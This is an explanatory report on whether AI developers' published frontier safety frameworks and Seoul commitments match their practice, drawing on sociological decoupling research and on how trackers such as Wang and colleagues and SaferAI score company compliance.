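# Decoupling between published AI safety frameworks and what developers do

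## Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models says how it will test them for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds one. The American developer Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined in February 2025. Nobody was formally responsible for checking whether the companies followed their frameworks. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and its actual practice. This report is about whether, where and why AI developers have such a gap.

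### A simple rule and the terms around it

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A frontier developer is a company that builds them. The definition sets no fixed technical threshold, so the frontier moves as the best models improve, and a company that has fallen behind can argue that the commitments no longer cover its models.

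Most frameworks rest on conditional rules. Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) gives a simple example, that if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must not be able to get that help from it easily. In the fuller version, the developer may release the model only in a form that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Both duties matter because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet them should neither release nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

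The "if" in such a rule is a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a stated action. Companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models, compares their wording. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use such weapons. OpenAI's was the ability to give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. Meta's was the ability to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's if a rival product already offered the same help.

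A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, and therefore how close it is to a threshold. The ideal test for the weapons rule would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers approximate it. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks of similar difficulty using a pathogen that cannot spread among people. They can also have a human expert give advice in place of the model and see which steps it helps with most. The most common method in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment, was to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology, which is much cheaper.

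Answering questions is easier than coaching someone through laboratory work, so a poor score is some evidence that a model is below the threshold, but a good score leaves the question largely open. Even a poor score can mislead, because better prompts, further training or extra tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed. Some developers therefore leave a margin by acting when tests suggest that a model is near a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, describes several cases from 2025 in which developers applied stronger safeguards after new models set off early warnings, or because they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed the threshold. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a matter of judgement, which a voluntary framework leaves to the developer.

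Developers commonly accompany a model with a system card (also called a "model card") that reports its test results and safeguards. A framework states what the company will do with any model, and outsiders can look in the card for signs that it did so with a particular one.

### What a framework contains

AI safety frameworks have various names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy and Preparedness Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) finds that a typical framework has four parts. In risk identification, the company describes how its systems could lead to catastrophe and sets thresholds. Risk assessment covers the tests and how the company will interpret their results. Risk mitigation matches each level of danger with safeguards and includes red lines at which the company must stop. Risk governance covers who makes sure the company follows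 the framework and who outside the company hears about it.

All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 contained safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a provision for updates. Nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

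### How the idea spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, originated the idea and advised Anthropic, which published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A level 2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but offers nothing useful beyond what a search engine can supply. A level 3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows low-level autonomous capabilities, and requires much stricter security. Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet the standard for the level its models had reached.

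A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general case for such policies. METR argued that they could appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry, because they would halt development only if tests found dangerous abilities. Companies could also adopt them quickly, and regulators could later learn from the companies' experience. But METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also proposed a clause under which a developer might in some scenarios continue if it believed its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

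The British government urged the industry to adopt "responsible capability scaling" around the time of its first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the call and asked for all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, the month governments and companies met again in Seoul.

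### The text of the Seoul commitments

The two host governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, officials updated the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to add signatories, which the regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The last two are Chinese. Until then Zhipu.ai had been the only Chinese signatory, though 17 Chinese companies had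 made separate pledges in China in December 2024.

Only one of the promises has a deadline. In the full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies commit to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three days after the four late signatories joined. The companies also say they will use the framework to "demonstrate" that they have developed and deployed their models responsibly, but a framework describes intended conduct, and publishing one cannot show that the conduct took place.

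Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. They agree to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must also set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them and give concrete examples. They agree to say how they will keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do these things.

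The second outcome, accountability, takes up a single paragraph, in which the companies promise to adhere to the preceding commitments and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources to do so. These arrangements are entirely internal to the companies.

The third outcome is transparency, with wide exceptions. Companies promise to publish information about how they are carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text leaves these judgments to the company. Companies must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks, their framework and their adherence to it. Under a literal reading, a company could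 meet this requirement by explaining that outsiders take no part.

The companies also make two promises outside the numbered paragraphs that are important for checking compliance. They promise to publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations, which is the closest the text comes to requiring a system card. They also say their approaches "may evolve", but promise to disclose changes, with reasons, in public updates.

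The commitments are voluntary, with no named monitor, penalties or complaints procedure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, describes them as pledges by self-selected participants in a field where developers define the risks, choose the criteria and revise their commitments unilaterally. In the government's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an earlier report that three of four developers had yet to give British testers the access to unreleased models that they had agreed to at Bletchley.

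It was left to volunteers to check whether companies had kept their Seoul commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions no official review after the Paris deadline, only a civil society tracker of which companies had kept them. Frameworks have since gained some legal force in the European Union and California, but the Seoul text has none.

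### Five questions to ask of a promise

"Did the company keep its commitment?" is too coarse a question, because the commitments contain several promises and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Basis in the Seoul text | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Publication of a framework by the Paris summit | Company websites and publication dates |
| Did the company disclose its test results? | Public reporting of capabilities and limitations; transparency about implementation | System cards and the dates of model releases |
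| Did it obey its thresholds? | Processes for models that reach a threshold; adherence | Test results, safeguards and decisions, many of them internal |
| Did it weaken the promise? | Public updates, with reasons, when approaches change | Successive versions of the framework |
| Does following the framework reduce risk? | Effective management of risk | Evidence about the threats and the safeguards |

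The answers can differ. A developer that has adopted the rule about novices and weapons may publish it and never report a test. It may report that a model crossed the threshold and release the model anyway without the safeguards. It may comply with the rule after raising the threshold a week before the release. Even if it follows an unchanged rule, the danger may remain because the threshold was too high from the start or the safeguards are easy to get around.

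Whether a company has a framework is the easiest of these to establish, and whether it follows the framework is among the hardest. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that the people who carry out a framework know far more about it than anyone else, including their board and most of their colleagues. They propose compliance reviews, in which an independent party assesses whether a company follows its framework. Vague wording makes compliance even harder to assess. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an outsider who sees no pause can hardly tell whether it kept the promise.

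Most assessments examine a framework at a single point in time, so revisions need to be considered separately. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, observes that a standard that can change unnoticed cannot be used to hold anyone to account. The frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies*, for example, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026. A revision may be an improvement or a sensible response to new evidence, so the number of versions alone is little evidence of whether the policies are getting stronger or weaker.

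Full compliance with a framework would not show whether the framework reduces risk. Homewood and colleagues assign that question to a separate adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are enough to mitigate the danger. There is little evidence for such a judgement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that regulators and operators use in aviation and nuclear power. A developer could therefore keep all its commitments and still be unable to say how much risk remained.

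## What sociologists mean by decoupling

Sociologists use "decoupling" to describe a gap between an organisation's stated policies and what it does. A company that ignores its own safety policy may be lying, or may have tried to follow the policy and failed, but the gap may also be a settled arrangement that nobody planned and that suits nearly everyone involved. Sociologists developed the idea from schools, hospitals and other organisations whose results are hard to measure, and later applied it to governments and corporations.

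### Policies as a source of legitimacy

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) looked for an explanation of formal structure (an organisation's departments, positions, policies and stated goals) that would hold even if the written structure had little effect on the work. Researchers kept finding that people often did not do what the structure prescribed. Staff broke rules, decisions were not carried out, and inspections were too vague to control anything. Most scholars of the time explained formal structure as the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. These findings undermined that explanation because it assumes that people follow the structure.

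Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures because these confer legitimacy. A society comes to regard certain professions, programmes and procedures as the proper way to pursue a goal, and people then take them for granted without checking whether they work. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs "myths", although a procedure based on a myth may also be effective. An organisation that adopts the approved arrangements looks responsible to its investors, its staff, the courts and the government. One that leaves them out looks negligent, and may lose support or face legal liability. A company can therefore benefit from hiring economists even if nobody reads or believes their analyses, because the analyses reassure investors and let managers show that they were prudent if the plan fails. Similarly, a no-smoking sign protects a company from a charge of negligence even if nobody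 enforces the rule.

Powerful organisations also help write the rules that others must follow. Meyer and Rowan's example is the car industry, which tries to shape both public opinion and the legal standards for an adequate car. Anthropic did something similar when it urged other developers to adopt frameworks like its own. The theory predicts that a respectable policy will spread quickly, as frameworks did. A simpler explanation, that frameworks are a good idea, predicts the same thing, so the speed of adoption cannot show which is right.

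### How policy and practice stay apart

When an organisation adopts a policy to gain legitimacy, the policy can conflict with getting its work done. Following it takes time and money and may bring no practical return. General rules often fit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum does not suit the pupils in a given class. Rules from different sources may also contradict one another. A developer that has promised lengthy tests faces this kind of conflict whenever another company is about to release a competing model.

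Meyer and Rowan considered several ways to handle a conflict between policy and work, and found a drawback in each. An organisation could refuse to adopt the policy, but it would lose the support that the policy brings. It could follow every rule to the letter, but it would be unable to deal with the outside world. It could admit that the policy does not match the work, which would destroy the policy's value, or promise reform, which would concede that its present arrangements are inadequate. Decoupling avoids these problems. The organisation keeps the policy, lets people do the work as circumstances demand, and avoids comparing the two too closely.

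In practice, managers delegate the work to professionals and do not monitor it. They define goals by activity rather than results, so a hospital's goal is to treat patients rather than to cure them, and they avoid collecting data on how well the work succeeds. Staff solve practical problems informally, because applying the formal rules strictly would produce contradictions.

Decoupling depends on an assumption of good faith. Managers and employees assume that everyone is doing their job properly, and they overlook anomalies that would cause embarrassment. Inspection threatens this assumption because it implies that somebody may be incompetent or dishonest, and because it may turn up evidence that they are. Organisations therefore keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a formality. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments often cooperate by accepting credentials and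 stated goals at face value, because this makes for a more stable relationship than checking would.

Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in an organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse than tightly controlled ones. So evidence that an AI developer had decoupled its framework from its practice would not show that its safety staff were insincere or that its models were dangerous.

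Meyer and Rowan expected tight control where outsiders can judge an organisation's product and decoupling where they cannot. Buyers can inspect a car and reject it, for example, but nobody can easily show that a school has failed to educate a graduate. AI developers do both kinds of work. Their customers notice quickly if a model writes bad code, but cannot observe a catastrophe that good safeguards prevented. A developer would therefore be expected, on this theory, to manage its models' performance more closely than their safety.

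*Institutionalized Organizations* illustrates its argument with examples but does not test it. Share buybacks later offered an unusually clean test, because it is easy to check whether a company that announces a buyback goes on to buy its shares. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling* (2001), followed large American corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing companies to show that they controlled their managers. Some companies carried out the buybacks they announced, while others left them largely symbolic, a difference that is harder to check for most promises about AI safety.

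### Governments that sign and do not comply

In *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997), Meyer, John Boli, George Thomas and Francisco Ramirez applied the same reasoning to countries. They argued that governments copy shared global models of how a proper state behaves, which sociologists call the world polity. This helps explain why very different countries have similar ministries, school curricula and environmental laws. It also suggests that many of these structures will have little to do with what happens in the country.

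Guatemala ratified its first global human rights treaty in 1982, at a time of extensive political imprisonment and murder. By 1992 it had ratified all six of the main UN human rights treaties, and in 1994 and 1995 the violations reached an extreme. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, use the case to introduce their argument that once most states have ratified a treaty, the rest begin to look deviant. Governments then ratify without the will or the ability to comply, so the gap between commitment and practice is likely to widen as more states ratify. If the same holds for AI, the companies that adopt frameworks last, under the most pressure, would be the least likely to follow them.

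Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tested their argument on 153 states between 1976 and 1999. For each state and year, they used a five-point score for political murder, torture, forced disappearance and political imprisonment, based mainly on US State Department reports. They counted how many of the six treaties the state had ratified. To measure its exposure to outside campaigners, they also counted how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. They controlled for wealth, trade, population, democracy and the state's previous record.

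States that had ratified more treaties tended to have worse records. For an average democracy with no links to international organisations, the estimated chance of "widespread" repression, the middle point on the scale, was 21% with no treaties and 33% with all six. The figures for an average autocracy were 32% and 46%. States with stronger links to international organisations tended to have better records. Among states that had ratified no treaties, the estimated chance of widespread repression with strong links was 14% instead of 21% for democracies and 24% instead of 32% for autocracies.

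The evidence that ratification does harm is weak. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for influences that affected all states in a given year, the estimated effect of treaties fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant, though the association with international organisations remained. They also could not tell whether ratifying made governments more repressive, by giving them cover, or merely failed to stop governments that were already getting worse. They found no sign that ratification improved a government's conduct, which is a more robust result.

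A government may also attract closer scrutiny after it ratifies a treaty, and so look worse without behaving worse. To check for this, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui compared the State Department's coverage of torture in 14 countries before and after they ratified the Convention against Torture. They found no systematic change. But by their own figures, the coverage of 11 of the 14 countries was longer three years after ratification than three years before. The State Department may have been writing longer reports about every country, but the check is still less reassuring than they suggest. Anyone who scores AI developers faces the same difficulty, because a company that publishes detailed test results gives its critics more material than one that publishes nothing.

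### Corporate pledges and the chemical industry

Companies make voluntary promises of this kind too. The two largest global schemes for corporate social responsibility are the UN Global Compact and the Global Reporting Initiative, a non-governmental body that helps companies report on their social and environmental conduct. *Globalization and commitment in corporate social responsibility* (Lim and Tsutsui, 2011) examined who joined these schemes and what followed. The study's data covered 99 countries, according to the University of Michigan's *Many companies fall short of social responsibility promises*.

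Links to international non-governmental organisations encouraged companies to sign up. This pressure led to substantive commitment in developing countries but to ceremonial commitment (pledges that companies do little to carry out) in developed countries. Liberal economic policies made ceremonial commitment more common in developed countries. Lim and Tsutsui suggested that companies in liberal economies may use such pledges to avoid regulation. They attributed the pattern in developed countries to companies lacking the will, rather than the capacity, to keep their promises.

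Most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments come from rich countries, so the result is discouraging, but it concerns a fairly modest kind of follow-through. The University of Michigan describes the stronger commitments as including disclosure to the UN and the Global Reporting Initiative. Such disclosure is closer to publishing a system card than to obeying a threshold, since a company could report thoroughly on its conduct and still behave badly.

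The result also seems to conflict with the treaty study, in which links to the same sort of organisations were associated with better conduct. Both findings could be true if pressure to sign produces signatures, including insincere ones, while pressure after signing can expose broken promises. This is a conjecture, because neither study separates the two kinds of pressure, but evidence about AI developers could test it.

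Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, is a closer precedent for the Seoul commitments. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry's trade association started it in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of chemical companies. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they had emerged only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. A disaster at one company also damages the reputations of the others. Every company therefore gains if the industry behaves well, but each can save money by leaving the effort to the rest.

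King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found no evidence that members of Responsible Care cleaned up faster than other companies. Supporters of self-regulation had expected the programme to make good environmental practice normal among its members. King and Lenox sided with critics, who had expected companies to enjoy the reputation without doing the work because the programme had no explicit sanctions. They concluded that the opportunity to free-ride could overcome the pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation was difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

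The comparison with non-members was essential. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Members could therefore point to falling pollution that the programme had not caused. The comparison is imperfect, because companies chose whether to join, and heavy polluters may have had more reason to want the credibility of membership. A similar comparison is even harder for AI, because most of the best-known developers signed the Seoul commitments, leaving few similar companies to compare them with.

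The chemical industry replied that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. If the original programme was largely ceremonial, outside criticism may have helped make it more substantive. However, the reply is the industry's own account and describes procedures rather than results.

### When an organisation keeps its policy and misses the goal

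In all these cases the question was whether organisations did what they had promised. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) argues that this focus hides a more common and more consequential problem. Under growing demands for transparency and accountability, many organisations now carry out their policies, but with little evidence that doing so achieves the policies' purpose. Bromley and Powell call this a gap between means and ends, rather than between policy and practice.

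If a developer promised to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, and tested every model with written questions, it would have kept its promise even if the questions failed to reveal the danger. An auditor who compared the policy with the practice would find nothing wrong.

Bromley and Powell expect that when organisations try to monitor work whose connection to the goal is unclear, they will develop more complicated internal structures, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their core goals. A developer could likewise keep adding committees and reports and revising its safety framework without anyone learning whether the risk had fallen. But if later versions rested on better evidence about the danger, that would suggest the developer was learning.

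### Empty promises that later bind

Decoupling need not be permanent. Sociologists call it "recoupling" when a policy that was only formal comes to govern practice. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) traced this process in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency's leaders disliked a policy on ideological grounds and adopted it only for show. But they needed people to perform the required procedures, and as the make-up of the staff changed, practice moved towards the policy. An AI company that hires researchers to run its dangerous-capability evaluations may similarly end up with staff who believe in those evaluations.

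Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes a rougher case of recoupling at an urban elementary school in the United States. Teachers there had been used to considerable freedom, and turmoil followed when a new principal began to enforce accountability rules in their classrooms. Recoupling is not always an improvement, because rules that nobody expected to apply strictly may work badly when someone enforces them.

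Pressure to honour a commitment can also come from outside. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call their overall result a "paradox of empty promises". Governments that ratified treaties they did not intend to honour helped make human rights a standard that campaigners could use against them, and the campaigners supplied some of the enforcement that the treaties lacked. Chilean activists, for example, worked with Amnesty International to publicise forced disappearances, and governments could no longer easily dismiss such complaints as interference in their internal affairs.

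This is weaker evidence for the value of signing than it may appear. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that campaigners can influence a government whether or not it has ratified the treaties, and they measured exposure to campaigners, not the effect of any particular promise. Their data fit the view that widespread ratification strengthened the general standard, but do not show that a government's own signature later constrained it. Eric Neumayer (2005) found more direct benefits from ratification, mainly in states with accountable democratic governments or a strong civil society. This implies that a promise is most likely to constrain an AI company where someone is able and willing to hold the company to it.

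### Ethics staff inside technology companies

Many technology companies employed staff to work on AI ethics before safety frameworks existed, and critics dismissed much of this work as "ethics washing". In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) used decoupling theory to examine what happened inside the companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible-AI initiatives. Four others worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

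The ethics staff rarely met open hostility. Coworkers liked the idea of their work and often said they were happy to help. But senior managers seldom gave the ethics staff the authority to require changes, or enough money and time to do the job. Ali and colleagues traced these problems to three features of the companies.

The most important obstacle was the priority of product launches. Product managers controlled schedules and resources, and resisted recommendations that would delay a release. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model, when changes were expensive. The second obstacle was measurement. Companies rewarded employees for improving figures such as revenue or monthly users, but ethical improvements were hard to express in numbers. One intern had to find evidence concrete enough to persuade the company that it would lose more money by ignoring a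 harm than by acting on it. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. Constant reorganisation also broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

Without formal power, the staff depended on persuasion. One interviewee avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Such tactics sometimes worked, depending on the people involved, but they also left individuals exposed. One man quit because he expected that he would have to be the whistleblower if a problem emerged close to a launch, and saw no protections for himself. A director outside the ethics team said that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for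 racial bias in its algorithms. His trust in the company is close to the assumption of good faith that Meyer and Rowan described.

Ali and colleagues' 25 interviews can show how a gap arises but not how common it is. They contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. The study also concerned ethics work in general, not policies on catastrophic risk. That difference may matter a good deal, because the interviewees wanted compulsory reviews early in development and the power to require changes before a launch. A safety framework with thresholds and conditions for halting a release offers something like this on paper. But if launch pressure was the real obstacle, developers could override a written threshold as easily as they overrode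 an ethics team.

### Predictions for AI developers

A careless user can make decoupling theory fit almost any outcome by calling a broken promise decoupling and a kept one recoupling. The theory is useful only if some observations would count against it. The studies of schools, treaties and corporate pledges suggest five predictions about AI developers.

1. Companies will keep cheap and visible promises more reliably than costly or hidden ones. More of them will publish a framework than will publish full test results with every model, and lapses will cluster around competitive launches. The prediction fails if companies report their tests and obey their thresholds about as reliably as they publish frameworks, even when this delays an important release.

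2. The frameworks will resemble one another more than the practices behind them do. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to share a formal structure and differ in their actual work. Evidence that companies with similar frameworks test their models equally thoroughly, and protect them equally well, would count against this.

3. Developers will accept scrutiny of their documents more readily than scrutiny of their conduct. They would prove this wrong by regularly commissioning independent compliance reviews that no law required, and by leaving the reviewers free to publish unfavourable results.

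4. Pressure after a promise will matter more than the promise itself. Developers should keep their word more often where employees, journalists, trackers or regulators can detect a breach and make it costly. If closely watched companies behave no better than others, the prediction is wrong, although any test must allow for the fact that outsiders catch more of the breaches at companies they watch closely.

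5. As outsiders get better at spotting broken promises, companies will add procedures faster than they add evidence that the procedures reduce risk. Frameworks will grow longer and change often, while estimates of the remaining danger stay vague. The prediction fails if successive versions rest on better measurements of how well the safeguards work and how much risk is left.

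## How trackers turn promises into scores

Trackers, the researchers and nonprofits that check AI developers' voluntary promises, publish percentages, letter grades or lists of alleged breaches. A low score can mean that a company broke a promise, kept it without publishing proof, or never made it in the first place.

### From a pledge to a percentage

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They covered testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for problems such as climate change. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on how well they kept these commitments.

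Scorers first have to decide which text they are judging. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises about models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. When eight more signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The July wording, like the Seoul definition of frontier AI, let companies that had fallen behind avoid the commitments. Wang and colleagues judged each of the 16 companies on its flagship model at the end of 2024, which applied the same test to all of them but did not always match the wording a company had signed.

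The next step is to split the text into indicators, which are yes-or-no questions. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. The researchers used the exact words of the commitments in each indicator to avoid adding demands of their own. The eight commitments produced 30 indicators, so scoring the 16 companies required 480 judgements.

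The researchers accepted as evidence only documents that the companies had published, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They collected blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed. A company received one point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and zero for the others.

The written criteria for how much proof earned a point could be strict. Amazon described its adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but got no point for reporting it because it left out the results. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who found security flaws, but got no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI systems.

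A cut-off date keeps the comparison fair, since the companies examined last would otherwise have longer to publish something. Wang and colleagues set theirs at 31 December 2024. Most signatories had at least 15 months before that date to act on their commitments, but Apple had only about five.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. If the two had each awarded points to a random half of the pairs, they would have agreed about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The disputed judgements averaged seven per company, enough to move a company's score by about 24 percentage points if they all went the same way.

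Ideally the company then has a chance to reply, since it may be able to correct a mistake or supply something it never published. In 2024, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done about the commitments for an MIT Technology Review article, and six answered. Wang and colleagues relied on published documents instead, but they released the reason and source for every judgement, so a company can dispute any of them.

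The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. This fits the prediction that companies keep easy promises more reliably than demanding ones, but the support is weak, because a method that counts only published evidence makes a promise look broken if the company kept it without publishing evidence.

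Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's argument about late joiners would explain this, but so would differences between the companies. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so promises about protecting model weights make little sense for them.

### What one indicator can change

Each of the 30 indicators is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total, so the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic differ by a single judgement. The effect is much larger on scores for individual commitments. The commitment on outside reporting of flaws, for example, has only two indicators, so changing one judgement moves a company's score on it by 50 percentage points.

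Wang and colleagues report two different averages for securing model weights. Their summary gives 17% and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. Their detailed results give 22.9%, because Palantir receives all three points there. Those three judgements account for the whole difference, and they also raise Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%, moving it from joint second-last place to tenth. The average overall score for all companies is 53% either way, and securing model weights remains the commitment with the lowest score.

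How trackers score promises that do not apply can matter as much. Anthropic made no models that produced images or sound, so Wang and colleagues gave it all four points by default for the commitment to mark such content. Leaving those four indicators out would have lowered Anthropic's score from 80% to 77%, and counting them as failures would have lowered it to 67%, level with Amazon and Meta. Default points also help explain why marking content had the highest average score among the commitments, at 92%.

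The ranking also depends on how the scorer calculates the average. Google ranks ahead of Microsoft if all 30 indicators count equally, but Microsoft leads 74% to 72% if the eight commitments count equally. Weighting by commitment also lowers the average for all companies from 53% to 49%. Neither method is obviously right, since nothing in the commitments indicates that one promise matters more than another.

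Larger differences in score are harder to explain away. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned them credit on two indicators about sharing information, but this explains at most seven percentage points of the gap. The scores are good evidence that these six companies documented more of what they had promised than the others did, but poor evidence that OpenAI kept its promises better than Anthropic.

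### Grading the wording of a framework

A tracker can also grade the promise itself. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the greatest risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on defining this limit.

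SaferAI scores frameworks on a seven-step scale. A framework receives 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment and 100% for an exemplary one, with intermediate scores of 50%, 75% and 90%. A firm promise to act scores higher than a statement that the company may consider acting. SaferAI weighted the criteria by importance within four areas (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk) and gave each area a quarter of the total.

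Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since the older industries had decades to develop their practices. A score of 18% therefore does not mean a company has broken 82% of its promises.

They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. This framework would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best provisions together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. A company can't easily argue that a provision is impractical when a competitor has already adopted it, although no company has tried to carry out all the best provisions at once.

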